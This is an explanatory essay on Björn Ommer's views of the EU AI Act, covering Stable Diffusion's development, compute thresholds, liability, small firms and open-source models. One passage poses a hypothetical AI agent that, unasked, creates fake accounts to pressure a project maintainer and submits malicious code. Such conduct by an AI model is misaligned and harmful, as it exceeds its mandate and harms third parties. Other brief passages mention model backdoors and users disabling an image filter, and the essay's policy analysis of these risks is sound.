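# Björn Ommer on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and European AI sovereignty

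## Ommer, Stable Diffusion and the law he was asked about

Björn Ommer is a professor of computer science at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. He heads the research group that developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions and that anyone can download and run at home. Stable Diffusion is an early and famous example of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video after learning from large collections of examples. Since its release in August 2022, German media and conferences have regularly asked Ommer about AI in general, including how the European Union should regulate it and AI sovereignty, both of which are outside his discipline. The EU now regulates AI through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. AI sovereignty is the ability of Europe's states, firms and researchers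 to develop and use AI without depending on a few foreign suppliers.

Ommer works in computer vision, which gets machines to interpret and generate images. According to *Structures in the fog* (2023), a portrait in LMU's magazine, he studied computer science in Bonn with a minor in physics, took his doctorate at ETH Zurich and worked as a postdoc at Berkeley. He was a professor in Heidelberg from 2009 and moved to Munich in 2021, where he holds the chair of AI for Computer Vision and Digital Humanities / the Arts. That career includes no legal training, and he talks about the AI Act as someone who builds the kind of system it covers.

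### A picture generator for ordinary PCs

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, the software adds random noise to an image step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to remove the noise one step at a time. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, guided at each step by the user's text. Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, because the network has to process the whole picture at every step, even though most of the numbers in it describe detail that hardly anyone notices, such as how each blade of grass lies. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced this work by adding a second network, an autoencoder. It learns to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent" representation) and to rebuild from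 it a picture that looks the same to the eye. The diffusion model does all its denoising on the small grid, and the autoencoder then turns the result back into pixels in a single pass. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and each step covers one sixty-fourth as many positions.

The measured savings were smaller than that ratio, since positions are only part of the work. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, Rombach and colleagues found the latent versions at least 2.7 times as fast as the pixel version, with better image quality. Too little compression left training slow, while a factor of 32 threw away detail that the model could not recover. Factors between 4 and 16 gave the best balance between speed and detail. As a result, users could run Stable Diffusion on a good gaming PC. It needed 6.9 gigabytes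 of graphics card memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

Training the model took about 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 Nvidia A100 chips and cost roughly $600,000, a sum few university chairs can spend on one experiment. Compression made it possible for a private person to run the model, but the first training still required somebody with a data centre.

That is one reason why so many names are associated with Stable Diffusion. The method came largely from university research. Four of the paper's five authors, including Ommer, worked at LMU and Heidelberg, and a German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation funded the research. The fifth, Patrick Esser, worked at Runway, a New York company that makes video tools. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Esser and Robin Rombach of Ommer's group then led the work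 on the public model. Stability AI, a London start-up run at the time by Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing cluster and announced the release. The training pictures came from LAION, a German non-profit that collects links to images and their captions from the web. LMU's press release *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credited Ommer's group with the underlying algorithm, which is roughly accurate.

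Ommer and Mostaque later disagreed over credit for Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don't Add Up* (2023) quotes Ommer telling Forbes that Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that his company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator, alongside the LMU group and Runway. Both accounts can be true if Ommer meant the method, which his group published in December 2021, and Mostaque meant the trained model of August 2022. Mostaque had already credited the Munich group in a November 2022 post, which Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press* reproduces.

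Ommer's interests in AI policy are those of an academic researcher, and they differ from Stability AI's. His four co-authors on the method behind Stable Diffusion all went on to work for Stability AI, and three of them founded Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, in 2024. Ommer stayed at the university. At a press briefing in January 2024, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the moderator asked how the AI Act would affect him and Stable Diffusion. Ommer answered that the exemption for research covered his own work, and that firms wanting to earn money with the technology faced a different question. He still has a stake in AI policy, because his group made its name with an openly released model and academic AI research would benefit from the public computing power he wants governments to build.

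### Why the group gave the model away

In 2022 openness was unusual. Google and Meta kept their image generators to themselves, and OpenAI let people use DALL-E 2 without showing them the model or its code. The companies cited the danger of pornography and fake news. Ommer replied in the LMU portrait that this logic would leave only a handful of firms able to do the research. In re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (2023), a short interview before the Berlin conference on digital society, he added that the pictures in 2022 were not yet good enough for most people to take them for real, so it was a suitable moment to let the public learn what was coming.

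That second reason supports releasing a model only while people can still recognise its output as artificial. Rombach and colleagues had warned in the original paper that cheaper generation would make manipulated images easier to produce and spread, and that deepfakes hurt women in particular.

Four terms from this episode recur in Ommer's later statements. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. An open-source model here means one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone may download, run and adapt, though some licences are more restrictive than others. Stable Diffusion's licence allowed commercial use but made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular task. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes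 mostly from graphics processors (GPUs).

In *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023), an interview with his university, LMU, Ommer said that the expensive initial training has to happen only once. If the resulting model is open source and lean enough for ordinary hardware, he said, users can fine-tune it on their own data without handing that data to a company overseas. He gave the example of medicine, where a diagnosis depends on patient records that hospitals should not be sending around.

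### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sixteen months before Stable Diffusion came out, and the proposal sorted AI by what people do with it. That scheme is still the core of the law. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. Article 6 defines the high-risk uses: AI in products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI that helps decide about people in areas like hiring, credit or migration. These uses are lawful, but providers have to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Article 50 requires disclosure so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The law places few or no duties on most other uses.

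Foundation models fit badly into such a scheme, because their makers cannot list in advance what customers will do with them. As Ommer remarked at the Science Media Center Germany briefing, the technology moved so fast during the negotiations that much of the early discussion no longer matched it by the end. The negotiators therefore added a separate set of rules for what the law calls "general-purpose AI models". Under Article 53 every provider of such a model must

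- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give the firms that build on the model the information they need,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

A second layer of rules applies to models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. At the briefing, Ommer paraphrased this threshold as a rule that foundation models above a certain size count as critical by definition. That slightly overstates the rule. The threshold measures training operations, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold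 poses no systemic risk.

The first Stable Diffusion came nowhere near the line. An A100 chip performs at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so 150,000 hours of training come to

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations,

or about a sixtieth of the threshold, and real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed.

The act exempts researchers and open-source developers, within limits. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. A company that sells a university's model is therefore a provider like any other. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. For open-source models, Article 53(2) removes the first two duties in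 the list above but keeps the two on copyright and training data. Models above the compute threshold don't get this exemption. Ommer welcomed both the research and open-source exemptions, but asked what should happen to a very powerful open model that people could use dangerously.

Ommer's comments at the briefing are his most detailed statement on the AI Act, but he was speaking about a draft. The negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the probable final text, a long legal document, leaked on Monday 22 January 2024, three days before the briefing. Ommer had joined at short notice because another expert had dropped out. He shared the panel with Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina.

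The act's substance changed little before it became law, but some articles were renumbered. The provision on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which both men cited as Article 28, is Article 25 of the final act. More important for judging Ommer, the standards and official guidelines meant to clarify the law's vaguer terms did not yet exist, so much of what he said that day was a forecast. Some of it can now be checked, because the bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

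### The record from 2023 to 2026

Apart from the briefing, the sources that give Ommer's own words at length are the two LMU pieces, the short re:publica interview and *Artificial intelligence is like electricity* (Lüber, 2026), an interview for the website deutschland.de. These can support an argument about what he thinks.

Other appearances are on record only in notices by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre to which he belongs. *Björn Ommer Gave a Keynote Talk on Generative AI at Re:publica* (2023) and *Björn Ommer on the Future of AI in Europe* (2023), which concerns an interview with the business monthly manager magazin, are each about a sentence long. *Björn Ommer Featured on IT-BUSINESS Podcast* (2025) is hardly longer. The notices show that he discussed computing power in the EU in June 2023, but not what he proposed.

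re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Björn Ommer* (2025) contains an abstract of his second talk there, on generative AI as an "enabling technology", his term for a technology valued for the many applications built on it. MCML's *Björn Ommer* (2026) accompanies a short film and includes one quotation, to the effect that AI should serve everyone, not only the owners of the most computing power.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | Subject | Source |
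|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Interview before re:publica | Full text | Reasons for open release, need for public debate | re:publica |
| June 2023 | Talk at re:publica | Summary | Prospects and dangers of generative AI | MCML |
| June 2023 | manager magazin | Summary | OpenAI, computing power in the EU, jobs | MCML |
| July 2023 | University portrait | Full text | Method, open release, human creativity | LMU |
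| November 2023 | University interview | Full text | Smaller models, dependence on foreign compute | LMU |
| January 2024 | Press briefing | Full transcript, in German | AI Act draft, small firms, European compute | Science Media Center Germany |
| May 2025 | Opening keynote at re:publica | Abstract | Enabling technology, sovereignty | re:publica |
| August 2025 | IT-BUSINESS podcast | Summary | Digital sovereignty, open source | MCML |
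| April 2026 | Research film | One quotation and a summary | Efficient models on consumer hardware | MCML |
| May 2026 | deutschland.de | Full text | Industrial AI, the race for chips and power | Lüber |
| September 2026 | n-tv (television) | Summary | Superintelligence, human misuse as the most tangible risk | MCML |

Only the January 2024 briefing discusses the AI Act in any detail. The one later interview with a full text, from May 2026, does not mention it.

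## Should the law regulate the technology or its uses?

At the January 2024 briefing Ommer came down on the side of regulating uses. A year earlier, he said, people had still talked about good and evil algorithms, and he was glad that the AI Act's draft now asked which fields of application were critical. His reasons are scattered over several answers in the Science Media Center Germany transcript. Put together, they make this argument:

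1. Generative AI is an enabling technology, and its possible applications run into the millions.
2. Society and business want some of these applications and reject others. Anyone who bans or restricts the model itself loses both kinds.
3. What people object to is the harmful result. In many cases it is secondary which technology produced it.
4. The law should therefore settle first which results it forbids, so that courts can at least pursue them afterwards. Rules about technologies and methods come behind that.

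The conclusion is about priority. Ommer did not ask the negotiators to strike out every rule on models, and he praised some of them.

The claim about results is the most convincing part. A journalist asked whether the AI Act left a gap, since it targets companies and authorities and hardly touches private people who misuse AI. Philipp Hacker, the law professor on the panel, saw no gap. He said that an insult written with AI is still an insult, and that criminal law already covers using a chatbot to plan a terrorist attack.

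The claim about restrictions is weaker because it is mainly an argument against bans, and the AI Act doesn't ban any foundation model. A duty to test a model or document its training data doesn't prohibit any application. The cost of complying may lead a firm to drop a product, but then the objection depends on how high that cost is.

### Atomic bombs and power lines

Ommer illustrated his point with the atomic bomb, to which others had compared AI. He said a bomb is relatively easy to regulate because its one purpose is to destroy something. He called generative AI a "multi-use" technology, extending the usual term "dual-use", which describes goods with both civilian and military applications.

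This is a fair reply to people who call AI a bomb, but the bomb is the easiest case for the argument. Nuclear fission, the technology behind the bomb, also has many uses, including generating electricity and producing medical isotopes. States still license reactors, and international inspectors track enriched uranium in civilian plants long before anyone could make a weapon from it. States accept this burden on the good uses because the worst use would be terrible and irreversible. Having many applications makes a technology harder to regulate, as Ommer said, but it doesn't show that the law shouldn't regulate the technology itself.

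His more recent comparison has a similar problem. In Lüber's interview of May 2026, he likened AI to electricity, which people produce because it powers millions of other technologies, not for its own sake. But the law regulates both electricity itself and its uses. Germany punishes people who use it to hurt someone. It also makes the owner of a power line pay for injuries the current causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong, and requires manufacturers to make appliances safe before selling them.

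### A hiring tool that discriminates

Hacker distinguished between rules about results and rules about development. Most existing law forbids a result, such as injuring or discriminating against people, whether it's done with a fist or an AI tool. The AI Act applies earlier, during development. It requires companies to use sufficiently diverse data to prevent discrimination, even though the law already forbids discrimination.

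Ommer called this moving responsibility forward, to those who enable others to act. He found it difficult to apply to a technology that spreads so widely, and asked who is liable when a firm uses another firm's product without knowing what comes with the foundation model underneath it. He was using "liability" loosely. As Hacker had explained earlier, the AI Act sets out who has to do what, while the EU's Product Liability Directive and national laws determine who pays.

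Hacker discussed software that ranks job applicants, a case that shows the difference. Suppose a model company trains a large language model, a software firm builds a ranking tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to fill vacancies. Five hundred men and five hundred equally qualified women apply. The tool shortlists 60 men and 30 women.

If the law regulates only the result, a rejected woman can sue the employer under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. The employer cannot defend itself by saying it did not mean to discriminate. Hacker said this liability requires no fault, which is true of compensation for the indignity but not of compensation for lost earnings. If she would not have got the job anyway, the act caps compensation for the indignity at three months' salary. But she first has to show facts that suggest discrimination, and all she has is a rejection letter. She has no obvious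 claim against the model company either, since the preamble to the Product Liability Directive says discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it. The employer may try to recover its money from the software firm, and the software firm from the model company, if their contracts allow it.

Under the AI Act, all three companies have duties before anyone applies for the job. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the software firm must examine its data for bias, state how accurate the tool is and design it so that a human can oversee it. The employer must provide that oversight and tell applicants about the system. The model company must give the software firm the information it needs to build on the model. None of these duties compensates the rejected woman. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027.

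What each party could have known differs a good deal:

| Party | What it can find out | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That she was not shortlisted | How the other 999 fared |
| Employer | That 12% of the men and 6% of the women made the list | Why the tool prefers men |
| Software firm | Whether the same CV scores lower under a woman's name | What the model learned from, unless the model company tells it |
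| Model company | Its training data, and how the model treats men and women in tests | That this employer is ranking applicants with it |

Hacker said that nobody should use a model to rank candidates without examining it first. An employer can check the model's published performance figures and known biases, and can filter its results to make them less discriminatory, though he admitted that users can hardly repair the underlying fault. The AI Act obliges developers to disclose the performance figures because users need them for these checks. Hacker expected arguments about trade secrets but thought the law had proven ways of settling them. He was less hopeful for applicants. The act gives them a right to an explanation, which he called a toothless tiger, weaker than what courts had already drawn from EU data protection law.

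A rule on results can determine who is liable in this case, but it is fair to the employer only if a rule for developers requires disclosure. Without that disclosure, the employer is liable for a fault it could have noticed only after the first round of rejections.

It is more reasonable to hold users responsible when they can check the output. AI tools sometimes invent references, and MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Tagesschau on AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Ommer insisted researchers remain responsible for what they publish with such help. That seems right, since a researcher can look up a reference in a minute. For private users more generally, he told the 2024 briefing that the answer was AI literacy, by which he meant that people should know the technology's limits and not take everything at face value.

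### Why developers might owe duties too

Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam, agrees with Ommer that a foundation model can serve countless purposes, but she draws a different conclusion. In *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog in Vorbereitung der öffentlichen Anhörung*, her written answers for a Bundestag hearing, Helberger (2023) argues that this is why the developer must think about safety from the start. Otherwise a flaw in the data or the model turns up in an unforeseeable number of later products. If two hundred software firms build hiring tools on one biased model, a law on results leaves each firm to discover the same fault after it has hurt someone, when the model's developer could have looked for it once.

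A firm that builds on a model may also need the developer's cooperation to judge whether its product complies with data protection or discrimination law. Helberger pointed out that many developers' terms of use ruled out such cooperation, and that some leading companies forbade outsiders to audit their models. Few companies have the data and computing power to build a foundation model, so a start-up often can't negotiate these terms and must accept them or do without the model.

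Ommer had more faith in the market. At the briefing, he hoped that suppliers would make their models more transparent in their own interest, without the law having to spell out much more. He reasoned that customers would stop buying a model that got them sued, and that they would not want to ruin their reputations. This might happen where customers can switch suppliers. But Helberger's evidence from 2023 points the other way, since the companies with the most sought-after models were also writing terms that kept outsiders from examining them.

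Hacker sympathized with both sides. He attributed the EU's approach to the complexity of AI, unequal information and concentrated markets, but said one could well ask whether all the rules for developers were necessary. In his closing answer, he said lawmakers should rely on existing discrimination and liability law for most purposes and stop prescribing every step of development.

Ommer made exceptions for biological and chemical terrorism and for cybersecurity, which he thought was badly neglected. He warned that a hidden backdoor in a foundation model would spread to everything built on it. Regulating results, as Ommer prefers, works worst in these cases. A court that can order an employer to compensate an applicant can't undo an epidemic, and the threat of prison won't deter a terrorist who expects to die. If a model could give substantial help with such an attack, somebody has to find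 that out before release, and the developer is best placed to do it.

In partial reply, Ommer said that developers work on this technology all over the world, so high hurdles in Europe may burden Europeans without preventing the harm. Hacker had already answered part of this. The AI Act applies to any system used in the EU, wherever a company developed it, and authorities can fine a foreign provider or bar it from the market. This gives them leverage over companies that want European customers, but not over an attacker outside the EU who uses a foreign model.

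These arguments do not justify regulating developers alone. Many risks appear only when people use a model, as Helberger stressed, and careful design has a limited ability to prevent misuse. She criticised the European Parliament's draft for concentrating on developers and wanted duties for professional users as well, such as checking a model's output before spreading it on social media. She also thought that design rules and transparency would not break up concentrated markets, and looked to competition and contract law for that.

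Ommer conceded the most on transparency. He called it enormously important for a technology that democratic societies are supposed to accept, and named it again when the moderator asked for the most important aspect of the AI Act. He gave the example of medicine, saying that nobody swallows a pill that regulators have not at least been able to look into, and that drug companies still make a great deal of money. He was arguing that companies can be open and still make a profit, and he did not propose that an agency approve AI models as it approves drugs. But in the industry he chose, the authorities do examine the product before anyone uses it. A transparency obligation also falls on the maker, so in accepting one Ommer no longer holds that the law should regulate only uses.

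### Is a bigger model a more dangerous one?

Ommer was more sceptical of the compute threshold. He objected that it treats every large model as potentially critical, when the law already deals with critical applications. He added that barring university research on the basis of model size would have conflicted with the freedom of research in Germany's constitution. The act's exemption for research avoided that conflict.

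Ommer's own work supports the doubt, although he did not make this argument at the briefing. Latent diffusion produced better pictures with less computation, so computation was a poor guide to what the model could do. At Science Media Center Germany's (2023) previous briefing on the AI Act, on 7 December, a panellist also warned that foundation models well below the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, could carry significant risks. But that speaker wanted more obligations for the smaller models, including on cybersecurity and safety. If size is a bad measure, the law may be too lenient with small models as well as too strict with large ones.

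A compute threshold does have one practical advantage. A company can count training operations before anybody has used the model, but it has to test the model to learn whether it can help with a cyberattack. The AI Act uses the count to decide who must do the tests, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold if their abilities warrant it. Ommer's criticism is a good argument against using compute to measure danger, but a weaker one against using it as a rough way to decide which models to test.

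### Misuse and superintelligence in September 2026

The argument so far assumes that somebody uses the model harmfully or carelessly. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, German journalists asked experts about a different fear, that AI might escape human control. In *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, an article for the broadcaster n-tv, Stoppel (2026) worked through a thought experiment about superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans.

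Ommer spoke to n-tv as part of this debate. A related-news item under MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured on ZDF NANO Talk* (2025) summarises his contribution as "why human misuse is the most tangible risk today". The wording is the institute's, so "most tangible" may not reflect his exact view. Taken at face value, the summary fits what he said in 2024, and if people are the main danger, the law can target those who misuse AI.

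But the most tangible risk need not be the only one or the worst, and "today" limits the claim further. Misuse such as biological terrorism is also a reason to have rules for developers, because they can make a model refuse harmful requests or not release it at all. A week before the n-tv notice, MCML had announced an interview with Ommer on the radio station WDR 5 under the heading "Why AI Systems Need External Review and Europe Needs Its Own Models". If the heading is accurate, Ommer in 2026 wanted outsiders to examine AI systems themselves, without waiting for a harmful use.

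He was also one of nine researchers who contributed to *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of statements on a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of powerful models. The editors write that the researchers as a group favour regulation and evaluation, and consider the risks real but hard to measure, though Ommer may have put it differently.

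Misuse is too narrow a category if an AI system can do damage that no user intended. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to get a change accepted into a public software project, but the volunteer who maintains the project refuses. The agent then creates fake accounts to pressure the volunteer and submits malicious code, though nobody at the company asked for either.

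Suppose, though, that an ordinary company had given such a model a job and the maintainer had suffered a loss. Criminal law usually requires intent, and the company might have had none. A civil court could ask whether the company had supervised the model properly, and perhaps make it pay for the loss. A plain warning that the target was real had not changed the model's behaviour, so the company could hardly have relied on better instructions. It could have cut off the model's internet access, but only the developer could have changed the model itself.

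## Unclear rules, small firms and open-source models

Ommer was bothered by how much the draft AI Act left open, and rarely called it too strict. At the January 2024 briefing, transcribed by Science Media Center Germany, he said the law was meant to create legal certainty, so that start-ups would know what they were getting into and could either raise money for an idea or drop it if Europe did not want it. He thought the draft had too many grey areas for that, and in his closing answer he worried that the courts would end up deciding what was allowed.

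He thought part of the trouble was that politicians wanted to cover every field so that they could say they had dealt with it. Anyone who tries to think of everything when a technology changes this fast ends up writing vague rules. Hacker considered some vagueness unavoidable, because a law that has to fit future technology needs general terms, and the courts had not yet had decades to interpret them.

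### From grey area to moat

A firm that cannot tell what a duty requires has to pay someone to find out or take a legal risk. Large companies already have legal and compliance departments, and Ommer said the AI Act is one more box for them to tick. A small firm has none, so it may decide a product is too risky and leave the market to large companies. Ommer called this a moat. He said, putting it "somewhat polemically", that small firms feared they would need more lawyers than developers, though he hoped it would not come to that.

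Suppose that dealing with the act costs a firm €100,000 a year, whatever its size. That would be 10% of revenue for a start-up that takes in €1 million a year, and 0.001% for a company that takes in €10 billion.

But clear rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors if following them costs enough. The start-up loses the same money whether it pays lawyers to interpret a vague rule or engineers to follow a clear one. Medicines, which Ommer compares with AI, are an example. Drug regulators spell out what they want in great detail, but clinical trials are so expensive that small biotech firms often sell or license a promising drug to a large company.

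The AI Act limits the fines a small firm can face. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, so the start-up in the example risks a fine of at most €30,000. An order to take its only product off the market may be a bigger threat.

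Hacker also worried about compliance costs for ordinary small firms with high-risk products in fields like medicine and education, where Europe is short of skilled staff and needs AI most. He did not think these costs would hurt start-ups that train powerful foundation models, because training is so expensive anyway. He also criticised the transition periods, which gave general-purpose models already on the market longer to comply than new ones. This favours established companies, even though the deadlines themselves are clear.

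### What companies reported

The best available check on Ommer's worry is *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They drew on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They picked companies of different sizes, including banks and carmakers, as well as civil society groups. Two researchers then sorted the interview statements into themes.

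Those themes match Ommer's argument closely. They include an atmosphere of uncertainty and fear, sceptical investors, firms avoiding AI or high-risk products, and a disproportionate burden on small firms. Two other themes fit his argument less well: compliance as a competitive advantage, and "calculated non-compliance", in which a firm accepts the legal risk and stays in the market. Most participants supported the act's aims.

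The study shows that people in the industry share Ommer's worry, but it can't show how many firms have given up a product. Hacker and colleagues handpicked the participants, who were unlikely to include a firm that had abandoned AI. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so participants were mostly describing what they expected. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. Hacker had also made the point about small firms in 2024. A stronger test would compare how many small firms enter high-risk markets in the EU and elsewhere once the duties apply.

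Some of the fear may have little to do with what the law requires. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, said at a briefing in early 2026 that some firms dropped AI altogether because they thought something was now forbidden (Science Media Center Germany, *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*). He tells them to go ahead, because he considers the bans manageable. He had helped write 20 or 30 pages of legal commentary on what counts as an "AI system", but thought a checklist of a few pages would help firms more.

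Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, told the same briefing that this definition was completely unclear and that the European Commission's contradictory guidelines had made it worse. This is the kind of grey area Ommer had in mind, and it affects the scope of the whole act. But Wendehorst rejected the idea that the act is a "regulation monster" that makes AI development in Europe impossible, and called the way people had talked about it a communication disaster. If she is right, clearer drafting would only partly help, because some firms are avoiding things the law allows.

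### What the later rules settled

In 2024 Ommer reserved much of his judgment until the detailed rules came out. He expected the first plausible interpretation of the act to have the best chance of being adopted. Hacker hoped for technical standards with concrete measurements that engineers could use, and for official examples of what was allowed, by the time the rules applied.

This more or less happened for general-purpose models. In July 2025, weeks before the rules took effect, the Commission published guidelines with numerical thresholds. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A firm that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Providers can also show that they comply by following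 a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety. The Commission also issued a template for the summary of training data. Hacker had welcomed this idea because it spares developers from checking 20 billion data points one by one for copyright.

These thresholds are the clear lines Ommer asked for, but they are based on compute, which he distrusted as a measure of danger. A small firm can apply them without a lawyer because they depend on almost nothing else about the model. A rule based on what a model can do would be fairer but harder to apply.

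The high-risk rules went worse. Standards were late, and the EU responded by delaying the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reported these dates when negotiators agreed on them.

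The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). The Commission had proposed it the previous November, so small firms had to guess for eight months whether to pay for compliance by August, and those that paid early gained the least from the delay.

The rest of the Omnibus mostly makes compliance cheaper. It simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger companies called "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which would help the software firm with the hiring tool. ACT, a trade association that had lobbied for relief, said the Omnibus addressed several of its members' concerns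 but left gaps.

Ommer had also warned that national governments might still have to settle some of the details. According to Simmons & Simmons, Germany's implementing law, in force since 29 July 2026, adds no substantive duties beyond those in the act. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the main supervisor. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that small firms can use its online tool for a first estimate of how risky their system is. It is also setting up a "sandbox" in which firms can develop and test AI under supervision. Small firms, universities and research institutions get priority access.

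In its comment on the draft law, *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) welcomed specialised supervision as a way to give firms legal certainty. But financial regulators and data protection authorities keep their own powers, and Simmons & Simmons note that the law has no binding procedure for cases where authorities interpret the AI Act differently. A start-up that sells credit-scoring software could get one answer from the financial regulator and another from a data protection authority.

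### Stable Diffusion under the final act

Ommer also worried about the act's treatment of open-source models. The draft eased the rules for them because openness creates transparency, an argument many researchers had made to the Commission. But it withdrew this relief for models that might be dangerous, which is why Ommer asked about very powerful open models.

The final act limits the relief mainly by the compute threshold, and open-source developers normally lose it for models above that threshold. This makes some sense, because publishing a model can replace part of the paperwork about it but not a safety test.

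How would the first Stable Diffusion fare? The earlier figure of 1.7 × 10^23 operations assumed that the chips ran at top speed for all 150,000 hours. At more realistic speeds the total is lower:

| Share of top speed | Operations | Compared with 10^23 (general-purpose) | Compared with 10^25 (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 × 10^22 | Half | 1/200 |
| 59% | 1 × 10^23 | Equal | 1/100 |
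| 100% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 times | 1/60 |

Large training runs commonly reach 30 to 50% of their hardware's top speed, so Stable Diffusion probably fell just short of the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. This estimate leaves out the text encoder, which OpenAI had trained earlier. Only the developers have the records to settle the question.

If the model did count as general-purpose, these duties would follow:

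| Duty | Developer that releases the model | Small firm that sells a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, information for other firms | No, if the licence counts as open-source | No |
| Copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes | No, unless fine-tuning took over a third of the original compute |
| Tests and incident reports for systemic risk | No | No |
| Machine-readable marks on generated images | Yes, if it also offers a ready-to-use generator | Yes, if it sells an image generator |
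| High-risk duties | No, if it offers only the model | Only if its product has a high-risk use |

"Developer" here means whoever put the public model on the market. Ommer praised the research exemption as an investment in the future. It would cover his group's experiments, but hardly a public release under a licence that allows commercial use. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the act applies in many more cases than AI researchers realise.

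The Commission's guidelines do not accept a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use, but they tolerate reasonable safety restrictions. Stable Diffusion's original licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of uses, including medical advice. A developer would want a lawyer's opinion on whether that list is a reasonable safety restriction or too broad a ban, and Ommer feared this need for legal advice.

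The small firm has no duties as a model provider if it rents eight A100s for a week, because that uses 1,344 chip hours, less than 1% of the original compute. The threshold is a third of the original compute, which is 50,000 chip hours, or about $200,000 at the price of the original training. If the firm sells an image generator, it has to mark the pictures as artificial. The Omnibus postponed this duty, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

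But if the firm makes the model part of a medical device, it needs to know what the model was trained on and how well it works, and the open-source developer doesn't have to prepare that information. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a shorter version of the Bertelsmann study, reports that companies working with high-risk systems had trouble getting compliance information, particularly for open-source models. The exemption saves the developer work but leaves some of it to the firms that build on the model. This is awkward for Ommer, who wanted small firms to build on open-source models.

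The relief also goes to large developers. Mozilla Foundation's *Openness & AI* points out that well-resourced companies such as Meta have released some of the most popular open models, in some cases with commercial plans. The guidelines limit this somewhat, since a licence that excludes companies with more than a certain number of users does not count as open-source.

### Can the public make an open model safer?

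A company that offers its model only through a website can block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take the weights back or stop users from removing the safeguards. The first Stable Diffusion came with a separate program that checked finished pictures and blocked those it classified as sexual, but users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code. The Omnibus now bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and open-source developers are not exempt from the act's bans. Authorities can enforce the ban against a company that sells such a system in Europe, but they can do little about an anonymous person who runs one at home.

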